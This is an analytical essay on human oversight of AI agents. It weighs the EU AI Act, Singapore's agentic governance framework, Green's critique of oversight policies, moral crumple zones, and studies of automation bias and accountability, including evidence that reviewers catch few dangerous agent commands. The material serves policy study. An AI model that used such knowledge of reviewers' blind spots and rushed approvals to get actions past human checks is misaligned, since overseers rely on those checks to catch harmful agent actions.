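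Suppose an agent ranks 300 job applications overnight and a recruiter reads the ranking in the morning. If no applicant hears anything until she has decided, she can still disregard or reverse all of it. With a stop button and an alarm for unusual behaviour, this arrangement could plausibly satisfy the article. If the agent also sends rejections overnight, the argument for compliance is much weaker, because some applicants may have accepted other jobs by morning, and the stop button would be of little use if everyone who could press it was asleep.

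*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective, whether overseers recognise automation bias, or whether they understand a system's limits well enough. Developing tests for these will be complicated.

The rule on automation bias is particularly hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act places the duty mainly on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many applications the recruiter has to review each day. Making reviewers aware of the bias may not help much either, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

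### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has published guidance written specifically for agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, starts from the view that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
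- irreversible actions, such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- limits that users set themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

By this standard, the manager's agent should stop before it sends the emails.

Under the framework, approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and may include a confidence score. A reviewer should be able to edit a plan as well as accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, the employer can require a written reason. If no human supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

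Some of this advice has better support than the rest. Refusing by default is sensible because it prevents requests from being approved when the reviewer is absent. A confidence score could mislead reviewers, since the model in the study by Xu and colleagues was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Short requests are easier to read, but they can leave out whatever is wrong.

To make sure approval stays effective, the framework recommends training, reviewers with subject expertise, and regular audits. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists tracking override rates and response times among the May additions. Both measures have the weaknesses discussed earlier.

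The framework includes examples from companies such as Dayos, which automates office software. Dayos rated each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

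Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. The company can withdraw someone's access after two weeks, but it can't make them forget what they read or return what they copied. IMDA presents such cases as illustrations, and the Dayos example includes no figures on the errors its reviewers caught or missed.

### Green's case against requiring oversight

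Dayos at least asked whether people could review the work before relying on them to do so. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments usually skip this question. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms that public authorities use, for example to help decide on benefits or bail.

He argues that the policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. The policies also cause harm, because officials can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the damage.

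Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* makes a similar complaint about companies. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by machines, so a company can set up a human review department instead of seriously considering whether it should use the technology. The article is an opinion piece, but the incentive is real because a reviewer who approves everything costs less than redesigning the system.

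Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The evidence requirement would be hard to meet for agents. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so an organisation couldn't cite manual approval as a safeguard unless its own reviewers did much better. It would have to test them on its own tasks, and perhaps again after each major change to the agent. Democratic approval makes sense for a benefits agency but little sense for a company's customer emails. A private employer could still adopt the evidence requirement and measure its reviewers' detection rate before relying on them.

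The first step of Green's argument is also stronger for some tasks than for others. The researchers who reviewed agents' papers on their own research questions found serious faults, and nine of 12 programmers fixed the refund error. A rule that required evidence would allow oversight in such cases, so it is more reasonable than abandoning human review altogether.

### Blame for the nearest human

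A reviewer who can't do what the policy assumes may still take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

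One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted as if the valve were closed, and they received much of the blame.

The manager could end up in the same position. Her agent correctly reports that it sent every email, and she assumes that every email arrived. If 40 customers miss their renewal date, the company can produce a log with her name, the time and the word "approved". The log records that she clicked, but not whether she had the information or time to discover the problem. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight are a fairer test of her responsibility, because they include the power to change the outcome and access to the relevant information.

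A named reviewer can be useful even if she catches few errors in routine review, because she has the power to stop a plainly unacceptable action if she notices it. The people affected can also turn to her. Under the EU's data protection law, a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

A complaint also makes the reviewer's job much easier. She may have no idea which 20 of 1,000 lists are wrong. If a customer writes that he renewed in March, she knows where to look, and an error is likely enough to justify an hour's work. But she gets a complaint only after the damage is done, and only from people who know that something went wrong.

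The reply is therefore a good reason to appoint someone who can refuse, investigate and put things right, but it doesn't justify treating her as a safeguard against errors she can't see or blaming her for missing them.

### Does accountability make people check?

The threat of blame might still be worthwhile if it made reviewers more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a follow-up to their flight simulator experiment. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, missing fewer events that the automated aid had failed to flag and following fewer of its wrong recommendations.

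The results were less encouraging for professionals. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights, and making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

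The largest recent study has the same problem. In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, who imagined working in jobs such as marketing or customer service and reviewed texts written by an AI. Some of the texts contained planted errors, such as a post announcing that a shop was open around the clock. In the first experiment, one group had to verify everything thoroughly and justify its decisions to a manager. The other group had to do only a basic check, which no manager would review.

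The table shows how accountable the two groups felt on average. The last column shows how much complacency scores rose with each one-point drop in felt accountability.

| Task | Felt accountability, low group | Felt accountability, high group | Rise in complacency per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 5.63 | 6.07 | 0.30 |
| Customer feedback report | 4.87 | 6.03 | 0.20 |
| Promotional email | 3.56 | 6.32 | 0.29 |
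| Refund request | 4.75 | 5.63 | 0.16 |
| Clinic appointments | 3.66 | 6.04 | 0.14 |
| Warranty claim | 5.14 | 5.96 | 0.32 |

All six relationships are statistically significant, but most are small. In the first experiment, the instructions changed felt accountability by only 0.44 points. Even if the whole relationship between felt accountability and complacency were causal, a change of that size would change complacency by about 0.13 points, while individual scores typically varied by more than a point.

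Le and Kunz conclude that lack of accountability is the main cause of complacency. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they analyzed how accountable participants felt rather than which group they were randomly assigned to. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. The groups' instructions also called for different amounts of checking, so even a difference between the groups could have come from participants following instructions.

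The link to actual mistakes is even weaker. In the first three experiments, felt accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted a wrong text, and was connected to mistakes only through complacency. For the post about opening hours, each point lower in felt accountability went with about 17 per cent higher odds of acceptance through complacency.

Less complacent participants were more likely to reject the two wrong posts, but complacency made no significant difference to whether people accepted the two correct ones. This suggests that the less complacent participants were checking the posts rather than just rejecting more of them.

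### Accountable for what?

In the warranty experiment, Le and Kunz also varied what participants were accountable for. They told some that the company would judge them on whether they followed its review procedure, regardless of the outcome, and others that it would judge them on the outcome, including customer satisfaction. Each extra point of complacency raised the tendency to accept a wrong letter by 0.43 points among participants judged on procedure. The estimate for those judged on outcomes was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

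Le and Kunz recommend outcome accountability on this basis, but the result concerns only how strongly complacency was associated with errors. At an average level of complacency, people judged on outcomes were no less inclined to accept the wrong letter.

Older research suggests the opposite. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review, concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they reach a judgement to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose view they don't know. If they know the audience's view, they tend to shift their own towards it.

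The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "process" means something different in each. A reviewer can follow every step of a company's procedure without thinking, but she needs reasons to explain a judgement. If the manager only has to tick "list reviewed", accountability produces a record of approval, whereas she has to do the count if a colleague may ask how many November contracts she expected and where she got the number. *The silent threat of AI complacency* (Wright, 2026) reports similar advice from Le and Kunz, that employees should know somebody will ask what they reviewed and why they approved it.

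It also helps to make only one person responsible for a check. In the clinic experiment, more complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's output when their work depended on a team, but not when they worked alone. Two reviewers may therefore each leave the checking to the other, unless they have to record separate judgements, as Article 14 requires for remote identification.

### Targets, time and who gives approval

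Accountability for errors competes with everything else an employer rewards. Suppose the manager has read a list and has a vague doubt about it. Approving a wrong list will cost her 200 minutes of apologies and repairs, and rejecting any list costs her $R$ minutes. As far as her own time is concerned, she should reject it only if

$$P(\text{wrong}) > \frac{R}{200}$$

If rejecting the agent's work takes the reviewer 10 minutes, a 5 per cent suspicion that the work is wrong is enough to justify it. If the rejection also makes her miss a weekly target, and she would give up 150 minutes to avoid that, rejecting the work is as bad for her as losing 160 minutes, and she has to be 80 per cent sure that it is wrong.

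A time limit can rule out a thorough review before the reviewer starts. If she has 40 lists and a proper count takes five minutes each, she needs 200 minutes. If her employer allows one hour, she can count 12 lists properly or spend 90 seconds on each of the 40. Suppose, for illustration, that a count finds half of the errors in a list and a quick look finds a tenth. Counting 12 lists chosen at random then catches 15 per cent of all errors, compared with 10 per cent for looking quickly at all 40. The quick look also leaves records showing 40 reviewed lists, whereas counting 12 makes it clear that nobody checked the other 28.

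The manager also wants the emails out by Friday, so she benefits from her own approval. In accounting, companies commonly prevent this conflict by not letting the person who requests a payment approve it. A colleague in customer service, who would have to answer the complaints, has a better reason to look for mistakes.

Such a colleague may be too strict, though, because she suffers from errors and gains nothing when the emails go out on time. She also doesn't know which customers are in a legal dispute. The manager could keep checking the list herself and hand over only the decision to send the emails, along with her own expected count and a note of what she checked. This is probably not worth the effort for an ordinary reminder, but it makes sense if most of the loss from a mistake would fall on other people.
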